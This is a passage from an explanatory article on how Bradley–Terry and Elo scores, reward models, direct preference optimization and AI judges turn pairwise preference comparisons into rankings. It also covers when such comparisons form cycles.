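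Butler and Whelan also describe how to allow for a judge who favours whichever option comes first. The model multiplies the first option's odds of winning by a constant, which it estimates along with the scores. If the constant is 1.5, the first of two identical replies wins 60% of the time. This could correct for some of language models' bias towards replies in a certain position, but only if the bias is equally strong for every pair. Ties can count as half a win for each side. Butler and Whelan say this can work well for estimating strengths, though it doesn't fit the model's assumptions about probability.

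### What the comparisons leave open

Adding 1,000 points to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Fang and colleagues list two common conventions for fixing the scores: making them sum to zero, or setting one outcome's score to zero. Three dangerous chatbots could produce the same win counts as A, B and C, and therefore the same scores, as could three excellent ones. A score alone therefore can't show that a chatbot is good enough. To set a threshold for "good enough", a developer has to check at least one version against a standard outside the comparisons.

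A large gap doesn't mean a large improvement either. If two replies differ only by a spelling mistake, judges might prefer the one without it 99% of the time, which would put it almost 800 Elo points ahead. The gap measures how reliably judges tell the replies apart, which is easy when the difference is obvious, even if it is trivial.

Even score differences can be undetermined if the comparisons don't link all the outcomes. Suppose judges compare A with B as before, and also compare two other chatbots, D and E, with D winning 60 times out of 100. Nobody compares A or B with D or E. The following sets of Elo scores all fit the 200 verdicts equally well.

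| A | B | D | E | Predicted win rate of A against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 61% |
| 147 | 0 | 570 | 500 | 8% |
| 147 | 0 | −430 | −500 | 97% |

Butler and Whelan call the win rate between unlinked outcomes "arbitrary", since any value from 0 to 100% is compatible with the data. More comparisons within each group don't narrow that range. The experts who never compared a landscape with a figure painting left this gap in their ranking. Judges who only compare replies to the same prompt leave the same gap, because their verdicts can't show whether the best reply to one prompt is better than the best reply to another.

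A single comparison between the groups isn't enough to produce finite scores. If judges compare A with D once and A wins, raising A and B further above D and E always makes the observed verdicts more probable, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. If they compare the two again and D wins, A and D get the same score. All score comparisons between the groups now depend on those two verdicts, even though there are 200 others. A third verdict in A's favour would make A's odds against D two to one and raise A and B by 120 points relative to D and E.

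Zermelo and Ford's general condition for finite scores is that, however the outcomes are divided into two groups, at least one member of each group has beaten a member of the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique solution, whereas a chain of comparisons linking all the outcomes isn't sufficient. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using a diagram with an arrow from each winner to each outcome it has beaten. There must be a path along the arrows from every outcome to every other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives an easier check that is sufficient but not necessary. A chain of comparisons must link all the outcomes, and each outcome in every compared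 pair must have beaten the other at least once.

The reader who ranked four replies on basic income fails this test because she was perfectly consistent. Reply B won all its comparisons, so the model can't give it a finite lead. Her verdicts determine the order of the replies, but estimating the gaps between them requires some inconsistent verdicts, as in Thurstone's method. Very unequal outcomes can cause the same problem. If one chatbot beats another 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of winning all of 100 comparisons. A developer can still get finite scores by assuming that very large gaps are unlikely, but the sizes of the gaps then depend partly on that assumption.

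### When no scores fit exactly

Most statistical work on the Bradley–Terry model assumes that true scores exist and examines how well a developer can estimate them. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start instead from the data, where each item consists of a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. They ask when the resulting win rates fit the model and what a developer gets when they don't.

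The win rates fit exactly if each response to a prompt can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. This condition is equivalent to the rule about multiplying odds. Pukdee and colleagues also show that the rule holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent, so that knowing which response won doesn't help predict which one lost. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers.

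For example, a developer might take every winner from a strong system and every loser from a weak one. Suppose the strong system gives reply A 20% of the time and the weak system gives it 5% of the time, while both give reply B 10% of the time. The ratio of the strong system's rate to the weak system's is 4 for A and 1 for B, so A beats B in 80% of the comparisons between them. These win rates fit the model perfectly, even though no judge has compared any replies. The scores measure whatever distinguishes the two systems, which could be length or quality, so a good fit doesn't show that the comparisons capture what the developer cares about.

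When a developer makes each winning response by editing the losing one, winners and losers aren't independent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may not fit, though win rates can fit the model even without independence. They concede that independence may be hard to test in data as complex as text.

When the model doesn't fit, maximum likelihood converges on the set of win rates closest to the true ones that the model can produce. The distance for each pair is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log-likelihood lost by using the model's win rate in place of the true one, and it is weighted by how often judges compared that pair. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models and Multiclass Probability Estimates* describes a similar weighted calculation from 1998, which combines pairwise estimates of which category an item belongs to.

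The weights can change the scores considerably. In the next table, A, B and C have the same observed win rates in both cases, but in the last column judges compare A with C 1,000 times instead of 100.

| | Observed | Fit with 100 comparisons per pair | Fit with 1,000 comparisons of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 65.2% | 63.0% |
| B beats C | 60% | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| A beats C | 65% | 69.8% | 65.7% |
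| Elo gap between A and C | | 145 | 113 |

A's lead over C has shrunk by 32 points, even though neither the chatbots nor the judges' preferences have changed. When the model doesn't fit, scores depend partly on which pairs someone chose to compare. The method in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids this by weighting all pairs equally and finding the scores that best match their log-odds. It would put A about 144 points above C in both cases. The disadvantage is that a pair with ten verdicts then counts as much as a pair with a thousand.

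Pukdee and colleagues tested their account of the closest fit on artificial data. They started with win rates that fitted the model, then shifted some wins around circles of three responses so that each response gained as many wins as it lost. This left the best-fitting scores unchanged, but no set of scores could now match the win rates. They trained a network on up to 131,072 comparisons of each kind, with these results.

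| Comparisons | Error in win rates, model fits | Error in win rates, model doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The learned scores approached the same target in both cases. With the most data, their typical error was 0.10 when the model fitted and 0.07 when it didn't, on a scale from −1 to 1. A developer who looked only at the scores couldn't tell that the predicted win rates were wrong in the second case. She could find out by comparing them with the observed win rates pair by pair. The remaining error of 6.6 points isn't all due to the model, since the error was still falling as the data grew.

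### How much data the scores need

Pukdee and colleagues find that two properties of the comparisons largely determine how well a developer can recover the right order from limited data. The *margin* is the true difference between two scores. *Connectivity* measures how well the pairs judges compared cover the differences the developer wants to predict.

Small margins require many comparisons. If one response beats another 70% of the time, about 20 verdicts are enough for a standard 95% interval around that rate to exclude an even split. At a true win rate of 53%, it takes about 1,000. Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of small margins with 16 artificial items and a network that learned to score them. One version kept the items' original scores, some of which were close together, and the other kept the order but spaced the scores evenly. The network learned the order more accurately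 from the evenly spaced scores, especially when it had few comparisons, and the advantage was greatest for the pairs that had been closest together.

Connectivity is a worst-case measure of how much two ways of scoring the responses disagree on the training pairs, relative to how much they disagree on the pairs the developer cares about. If two scorings agree on every training pair but disagree elsewhere, the data can't show which is right, and connectivity is zero. This happens with the two unlinked groups, A and B on one side and D and E on the other. For a plain list of outcomes, connectivity is the number of outcomes multiplied by a standard measure of how hard a network is to split in two. Adding the two comparisons between A and D raises connectivity from zero to 0.04. If judges had spread the same 202 comparisons evenly over all six pairs, it would have been 2.67. *Convergence Rates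 of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that the same network measure also largely determines how quickly a computer finds the best scores.

Pukdee and colleagues combine both properties in a guarantee. Accuracy here means the share of pairs that the learned scores put in the right order. When the Bradley–Terry model holds and the network is able to represent the true scores, then with high probability, for any gap k,

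accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C / (k² × connectivity).

C is larger for more flexible networks and shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons, and D is a constant. Halving k makes the second term four times as large, and halving connectivity doubles it. Because nobody knows D, a developer can't use the formula to calculate how many comparisons to buy.

Their experiments suggest that connectivity matters most when it is very low. They varied which of the 16 items appeared in comparisons. Connectivity was about 3.3 when they drew the losing items evenly and peaked at about 4.0 when they slightly favoured poor ones. It fell to 0.03 when nearly all comparisons involved the poorest items, and to 0.006 when nearly all involved the best. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losing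 items to raise connectivity improved accuracy only if the true scores were far apart.

They also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. Each model added one layer to a fixed Llama language model. They tested all four on response pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and used another reward model to decide which response in each pair was better.

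| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, so they cover fewer of the differences that matter for general instructions. SHP has smaller margins than either but much higher connectivity, and the model trained on it was more accurate. UltraFeedback has the largest margins, and the model trained on it was the most accurate, though it had an advantage because its training and test pairs came from the same dataset.

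Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and one comparison goes against it. HH-RLHF has nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, yet its accuracy is slightly lower. The margins are also the ones the reward models learned, since the true margins are unknown. Connectivity is easier to use because it depends on which pairs judges compare, not on their verdicts. A developer can therefore estimate it before paying for any verdicts and add pairs where the links are weak.

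## How a reward model ranks responses nobody compared

Public leaderboards can give each chatbot its own Bradley–Terry score because they collect many comparisons for each one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A single response, by contrast, usually appears in only one comparison. If 20,000 responses form 10,000 separate pairs, nothing links one pair to another, and any response the policy writes later has no score. A reward model can score all of these responses because it computes each score from the text of the prompt and the response.

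### Training on pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT. The researchers collected 33,000 prompts, mostly from users of OpenAI's earlier models. Language models generated four to nine responses to each prompt, and contractors ranked them. Ranking four responses produces six pairs and ranking nine produces 36, so the 50,000 comparisons mentioned earlier were probably whole rankings. The researchers built the reward model by removing the layer that turns a language model's internal calculations into words and training the model to output a single number.

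Training reduces a *loss*, a measure of how badly the scores predicted a verdict. For a winning response with score s_w and a losing one with score s_l, it is

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser) = ln(1 + e^−(s_w − s_l)).

If the network gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 69% for the first. The loss is 0.37 if the judge picks the first response and 1.17 if she picks the second. The size of the loss gradient for each score equals the probability the network gave to the verdict that didn't occur, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. If she picks the first, a training step that moves each score by half of 0.31 puts them at about 1.36 and 0.25, which raises the predicted win rate to 75% and cuts the loss to 0.28. When judges disagree about a pair, their verdicts move the scores in opposite directions. If 70% prefer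 one response, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85, where the predicted win rate is also 70%.

Because pairs from one ranking overlap, shuffling all the pairs together caused OpenAI's network to overfit in a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training pairs at the expense of new ones. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together, which also saved computation.

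Some developers also record how strongly the judge prefers the response she chose. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's judges could rate their choice significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap before calculating the loss, and used larger margins for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the gap of 0.8 counts as −0.2 and the loss rises to 0.80, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margins improved accuracy on helpfulness, especially for clearly different responses. However, a gap learned this way no longer converts directly into a win rate.

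### How scores extend to new text

Training adjusts the network's weights rather than individual scores, and those weights determine the score of every response, including those nobody compared. Sun and colleagues compare this to how sports analysts estimate a new team's strength from its players or funding before its first match.

A toy reward model starts every reply at 0.8, adds 0.8 if the reply cites evidence, and subtracts 0.2 for each paragraph. Among the four replies on basic income, reply B has two paragraphs and no evidence, so it scores 0.4. Reply A has nine paragraphs with evidence and scores −0.2. The model therefore ranks B above A, as did the reader who preferred B. If the policy then writes a new reply, E, with two paragraphs that cite a trial, E scores 1.2. The model predicts that E would beat B 69% of the time, although nobody has compared them. The weights could even have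 come from verdicts on other subjects.

The same model makes two mistakes. It gives the one-sentence reply D a score of 0.6, higher than B's, because it penalises length and has no feature that measures whether a reply says too little. It would also give 1.2 to a two-paragraph reply that cites an invented trial. More comparisons could correct the weights, but they couldn't help this model distinguish real trials from invented ones.

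A real network has far more features, and Sun and colleagues prove that the gaps between its scores approach the true gaps as comparisons accumulate. Their proof assumes that a fixed numerical summary of the text captures everything that determines quality, that quality varies smoothly with that summary, and that judges don't see too many lopsided pairs. It also assumes that each response has one true quality, which judges perceive with individual biases. If judges want different things, the scores blend their preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a result that identifying the different types of judge requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise verdicts.

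### The free offset between prompts

Among responses to the same prompt, a higher score means the network predicts that the response will win more often. Scores for responses to different prompts can't be compared this way. In the next table, the last column adds 3 to both scores for the first prompt.

| Prompt | Response | Score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Reply E | 1.2 | 4.2 |
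| Basic income | Reply B | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Write a poem | Poem 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Write a poem | Poem 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both columns give E a 69% chance of beating B and poem 1 a 62% chance of beating poem 2. But the poems score higher than the replies in one column and lower in the other. *Poolwise* (2026) states the general rule that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking within each prompt. Comparisons within prompts therefore leave one offset per prompt undetermined. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that replies written by people averaged zero, but this moved every score by the same amount, so the offsets between prompts didn't change.

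A trained network still ranks responses to different prompts against each other, because it uses the same weights for all of them. The toy model would give a two-paragraph poem without evidence a score of 0.4, the same as reply B, though no judge has said they are equally good. A developer who pools the responses to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring tenth as training examples may therefore end up selecting particular kinds of prompt instead of good responses.

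Ratings can fix the offsets, as they did for the landscapes and figure paintings. A network trained to reproduce ratings has a higher loss if its scores for one prompt are all too high, and *Poolwise* shows that this pulls that prompt's offset towards its average rating. Judges can also compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that this makes the verdicts more accurate, because such responses tend to differ more in quality. In their example, the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the logistic function of the gap in quality between two responses gives the probability that the judge picks the better one. She is right 67.5% of the time when both responses are to the same prompt. If the average quality for each prompt also varies with a standard deviation of 1, pairing responses to different prompts raises her accuracy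 to 72.5%.

Their experiments support this, at least with simulated judges. Reward models trained on comparisons across prompts were better at picking the best of many responses to one prompt than models trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when those same-prompt pairs were the two middle responses out of ten, and smaller when they were the best and the worst.

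But the simulated judge was another reward model, which scores every response on one scale. A person choosing between a poem and an answer about economics may be unable to decide, or may favour the response to the easier prompt. If the simulated judge had learned only from comparisons within prompts, its judgments across prompts would depend on its own free offsets for each prompt.

### When the right order is enough

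A reward model can predict win rates badly and still rank every response correctly. If the true scores of three responses are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.2, a network that gives them 50, 3 and 2 greatly exaggerates the gaps but keeps the order, so the best response is still the same. Sun and colleagues call this property *order consistency* and argue that it is all a reward model needs for choosing among responses, so developers don't have to use the Bradley–Terry model.

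Their alternative labels each response separately as a winner or a loser and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the response. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the response's score. Across more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, the classifiers generally selected better responses than the Bradley–Terry networks did. The classifiers also performed better with wrong verdicts, but the Bradley–Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of the verdicts were wrong. The verdicts again came from simulated judges, whose errors followed a formula, so the results don't establish which method would work better with human judges.

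The classifier doesn't make responses to different prompts comparable. Each pair within a prompt contains one winner and one loser, so an accurate classifier gives the responses to every prompt an average win rate of 50%, even if one prompt's responses are all excellent and another's are all terrible.

### Choosing and training with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This requires only a ranking of responses to the same prompt. The developer can show the chosen response to the user, or can train the policy to produce responses like it, as Meta did with the largest Llama 2 model.

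Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its average score rises, and usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known solution to this problem. The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The next table applies this to a chatbot that can only give replies E, B and A.

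| Reply | Score | Starting model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.2 | 10% | 41.8% | 89.9% |
| B | 0.4 | 60% | 50.6% | 9.9% |
| A | −0.2 | 30% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

With the stronger penalty, B remains the most common reply although E scores higher. Adding 3 to every score would leave the table unchanged, so the free offset doesn't affect the ideal policy. Doubling the scores would keep their order but have the same effect on the policy as halving β. For this kind of training, the reward model therefore has to get the sizes of the gaps between scores right, as well as their order.

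The penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety. Optimising heavily against the scores can eventually make responses worse. Meta found that a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly as the policy changed, so it collected new comparisons every week, using responses from the latest versions of the policy.

### Direct preference optimization

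Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution also works in reverse. If a policy is ideal for some set of scores, its probabilities reveal those scores, apart from an offset for each prompt:

score = β × ln(policy's probability / starting probability) + offset.

With β = 0.5, the chatbot in the table has raised E from 10% to 41.8%, which gives an implicit score of 0.71 before the offset. B has fallen from 60% to 50.6%, which gives −0.09. The offset is the same for both replies, so it cancels, and the gap is 0.8, as before.

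*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) puts these implicit scores into the usual logistic loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy itself can rank responses that nobody compared, because any response it could produce has an implicit score. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, tests such implicit scores alongside those of separate reward models. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

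Like the Bradley–Terry model, DPO has no finite best-fitting gap between two responses' scores when one always beats the other. The loss keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero, however strong the penalty is set to be. Raheja and Pochhi describe a variant, identity preference optimization, that targets a fixed gap instead. They also report that methods that learn only from a fixed set of comparisons need broader coverage of possible responses than reinforcement learning does. A policy that generates new responses during training can find good ones missing from the comparisons.

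### How often reward models match the judges

Two InstructGPT judges who compared the same responses agreed 72.6% of the time. To test how well reward models predict verdicts, the researchers divided the judges into five groups, trained the models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the verdicts of judges in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of new judges only slightly less often, at 69.6%.

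The reward models may have been close to the highest possible accuracy or eleven points below it, depending on how the judges' disagreement was spread across pairs. If the judges divide in the same proportion on every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that 83.6% of them favour the more popular response, since 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726. A perfect predictor would then match 83.6% of verdicts. But if the judges are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, no predictor could match more than 72.6%.

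Meta's results suggest that how accurately a reward model ranks new responses depends a lot on how different the responses are. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then tested each on new comparisons of the quality it was trained to judge.

| Judge's verdict on the preferred response | Helpfulness accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
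| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

These models date from 2023, but the pattern matches how people's own choices become less consistent when two replies are close. Accuracy also depended on the criterion the judges were using. The safety model predicted only 56.2% of the verdicts on helpfulness.

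Newer benchmarks mostly use questions with a right answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The best reward model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic responses and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". These figures measure whether a reward model recognises a correct response, so they aren't comparable with Meta's, which measure whether it predicts a person's choice.

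In one part of the benchmark, each prompt has several correct answers, as when it asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and keeps the gaps among the correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and wrong. If it scored "red" much higher than "green", training would teach the policy to avoid a correct answer.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

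Meta expected any improvement in its reward model to carry over to the chatbot, other things being equal. Later evidence supports this for best-of-n sampling but much less for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on a benchmark and had each one choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the choices, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

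They then trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones. Some high-scoring reward models barely helped when they and the policy came from different base models. Results also fell when the two had trained on different kinds of prompt. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

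The sizes of the gaps may explain part of this. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores affect training. In the example with β = 0.5, dividing all the scores by ten would leave the benchmark result unchanged, but the ideal policy would give reply E about 12% of the time instead of 42%. A developer can use a benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but has to train policies and compare them to choose among good ones.

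### Judges with written principles

Judges usually work from instructions, which can determine which response they prefer. OpenAI told InstructGPT's judges to put helpfulness first when they compared responses for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asks for something dangerous, the same judge could prefer the response that complies during training and the one that refuses during evaluation. The instructions therefore put part of the target specification into the data, although the reward model is trained only on which response won.

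AI judges make the written standard more important. As Rafailov and colleagues describe, people can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response, and have a language model make the comparisons. Constitutional AI uses written principles in a similar way. The AI judge's verdicts go into the same logistic loss as a person's, and the developer can collect them in large numbers, but any mistake in the standard affects all of them. An AI judge that strictly followed the four criteria for the reply on basic income would choose A over B, and the reward model would learn to accept the length that the reader disliked.

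A principle such as "choose the more honest response" leaves the judge to decide what honesty requires in each case and how much it counts against clarity. A checklist settles more of this in advance. It can also be used to score a response without any comparison, so a developer can set a minimum standard, such as meeting three of four criteria. This partly determines the offset between prompts, provided the criteria are equally demanding for each prompt.

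Developers can also revise the written guidance after seeing how well it works. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives AI judges evaluation guidance (a "skill") and asks them to pick the best of four responses from RewardBench 2. The researchers used 500 cases to develop the guidance and kept 1,263 for testing it. Guidance developed this way depends on cases where someone has already decided which response is best, so it is no longer wholly a description made in advance. For the safety cases, Malik and colleagues decided by giving rubrics to a language model and then checking every example by hand.

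## Why comparisons form cycles, and how often

No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If the verdicts form this cycle, a reward model's scores will conflict with at least one of them. Cycles arise when a judge uses different criteria for different pairs, when judges with different tastes vote on the same pairs, or when a judge makes mistakes. More reliable judges would remove the cycles that come from mistakes, but not those that come from real disagreement.

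### One judge with changing criteria

Suppose a judge compares two replies. If their lengths differ by 150 words or less, she picks the one that cites more sources. Otherwise she picks the shorter one.

| Reply | Sources | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 500 |
| B | 5 | 400 |
| C | 4 | 300 |

She picks A over B and B over C, because each pair differs by only 100 words. But A is 200 words longer than C, so she picks C over A. Each choice follows her rule, but together they form a cycle. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied choices of this kind in 1969, using gambles that differed slightly in their odds and payoffs.

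A judge can also create a cycle by picking whichever option is better on most attributes. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported asking 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students each made choices that formed a cycle, in which each partner was better than the next on two of the three attributes.

The same rule produces cycles among language models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares models on MMLU, a test with questions in 57 subjects, and ranks one model above another when it does better on at least two of three measurements, such as accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 of the subjects, at least one trio of models formed a cycle. For each subject, the search covered all 20 ways to choose three of six measurements, and many trios of models for each choice. The result shows that cycles are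 easy to find, but not that a typical trio forms one.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately builds cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It takes three responses to a prompt, decides each pair by a different rating, and keeps the cases that form a cycle. The resulting four datasets, of 216 to 363 cases each, are useful for testing methods but don't show how often people switch criteria.

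### Consistent judges who disagree

Three judges can each have a perfectly consistent ranking and still produce a cycle when they vote.

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three judges each compare three replies, A, B and C, in pairs. Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as the *Condorcet paradox*. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the nine verdicts gives all three replies the same score, since each wins three of its six comparisons. It therefore predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one reply in each pair wins two of the three comparisons (67%).

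A single chooser who switches between several rankings, as language models may, can produce cycles just as a group of voters can. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) discusses a model in which the chooser draws a ranking at random before each choice. If the chooser draws ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A each two thirds of the time.

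If three judges with nothing in common each rank three replies at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023) reports simulations with more options and more judges. The table gives the share of simulated votes in which the majorities weren't transitive.

| Judges | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | 6 options |
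|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5% | 17.1% | 32.6% | 48.9% |
| 10,000 | 9.2% | 27.4% | 48.9% | 68.6% |

With four judges and three options, the figure is 30.7%, probably because an even number of judges can tie and some ties break transitivity without forming a cycle. Real judges usually agree that some replies are bad, so their majorities should cycle less often than these.

### Judges who make mistakes

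Suppose three replies are equally good and a model judge always picks the one it sees first. If the developer shows A before B, B before C and C before A, the verdicts form a cycle. If she always shows them in alphabetical order, the same judge produces the consistent ranking A, B, C, which is just as meaningless. A lack of cycles is therefore not evidence that a judge is accurate.

If the developer randomises the order, each verdict becomes a coin flip. Three coin flips have eight possible results, two of which are cycles, so a judge who guesses will produce a cycle in 25% of trios. This is a useful baseline for the rates researchers have measured.

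### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Because verdicts on the same pair vary, statisticians define transitivity for win rates instead of single verdicts. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. The definitions differ in what they require of A's win rate against C:

- *weak stochastic transitivity* requires at least 50%;
- *moderate stochastic transitivity* requires at least the smaller of the two known win rates;
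- *strong stochastic transitivity*, the form mentioned earlier, requires at least the larger of them.

The table applies these requirements to the earlier chatbots, where A beat B 70% of the time and B beat C 60% of the time.

| A's win rate against C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 65% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
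| 55% | Yes | No | No | No |
| 45% (a cycle) | No | No | No | No |

Any win rates that fit the Bradley–Terry model meet the strong requirement. A's lead over C is the sum of two leads,

s_A − s_C = (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C),

and neither of them is negative. The sum is therefore at least as large as either one, and a larger lead always means a higher win rate.

The Bradley–Terry model can fail even when there is no cycle, as it did when A beat C only 65% of the time. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains such cases by splitting the comparisons into a part that fits one score per outcome and a circular part. Under the model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. Here they add up to 0.847 + 0.405 − 0.619, or about 0.63. Dividing this equally among the three pairs gives a circular part of 0.21 each, which on its own would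 make A beat B, B beat C and C beat A 55% of the time. That is too weak to reverse A's majority over C, so the order is still A, B, C.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous language models. The larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 votes that weren't ties, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues attribute the gap to related models giving such similar replies that voters decide on the few details that differ. Across the whole dataset, the log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as their scores implied. For unrelated models, the prediction from shared opponents was almost exactly right on average.

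This is enough to break strong transitivity. Suppose an unrelated model X loses to the smaller Llama 52% of the time. If odds multiply for unrelated models, the larger Llama beats X 62.2% of the time, less than the 64.7% that strong transitivity requires. Bakshi and colleagues' correction can't create a cycle, though, because it changes the size of the gap between two models but never which one is ahead.

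A failure of the strong form is therefore weak evidence of cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports that language models' own repeated choices violate the strong form in nearly every combination of model and dataset tested, by more than random variation would explain. The paper also claims that every random utility model satisfies the strong form. In a random utility model, how much the chooser likes each option varies from one choice to the next. The claim is true of the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's simplest case, but not of all random utility models. The person who draws ABC, BCA or CAB at random also fits a random utility model, and her choices violate even the weak form.

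### When a reward function can match the majority

A developer who needs only the right order of responses can use a weaker condition than the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, say that a reward function captures a group's preferences if it scores one response above another whenever more than half the group prefers it. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a function exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

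If the comparisons form a cycle, no set of scores can agree with all of them, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If there is no cycle, some response beats all the others. The developer gives it the highest score, sets it aside, and repeats this with the rest.

Checking every group of three responses is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

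Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is when a fixed number of judges, at least three, each rank n responses without ties. In the simplest case every judge independently picks one of the possible rankings at random. In the more general case, which they call the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A judge fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay between fixed limits as responses are added, then in both cases

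probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n),

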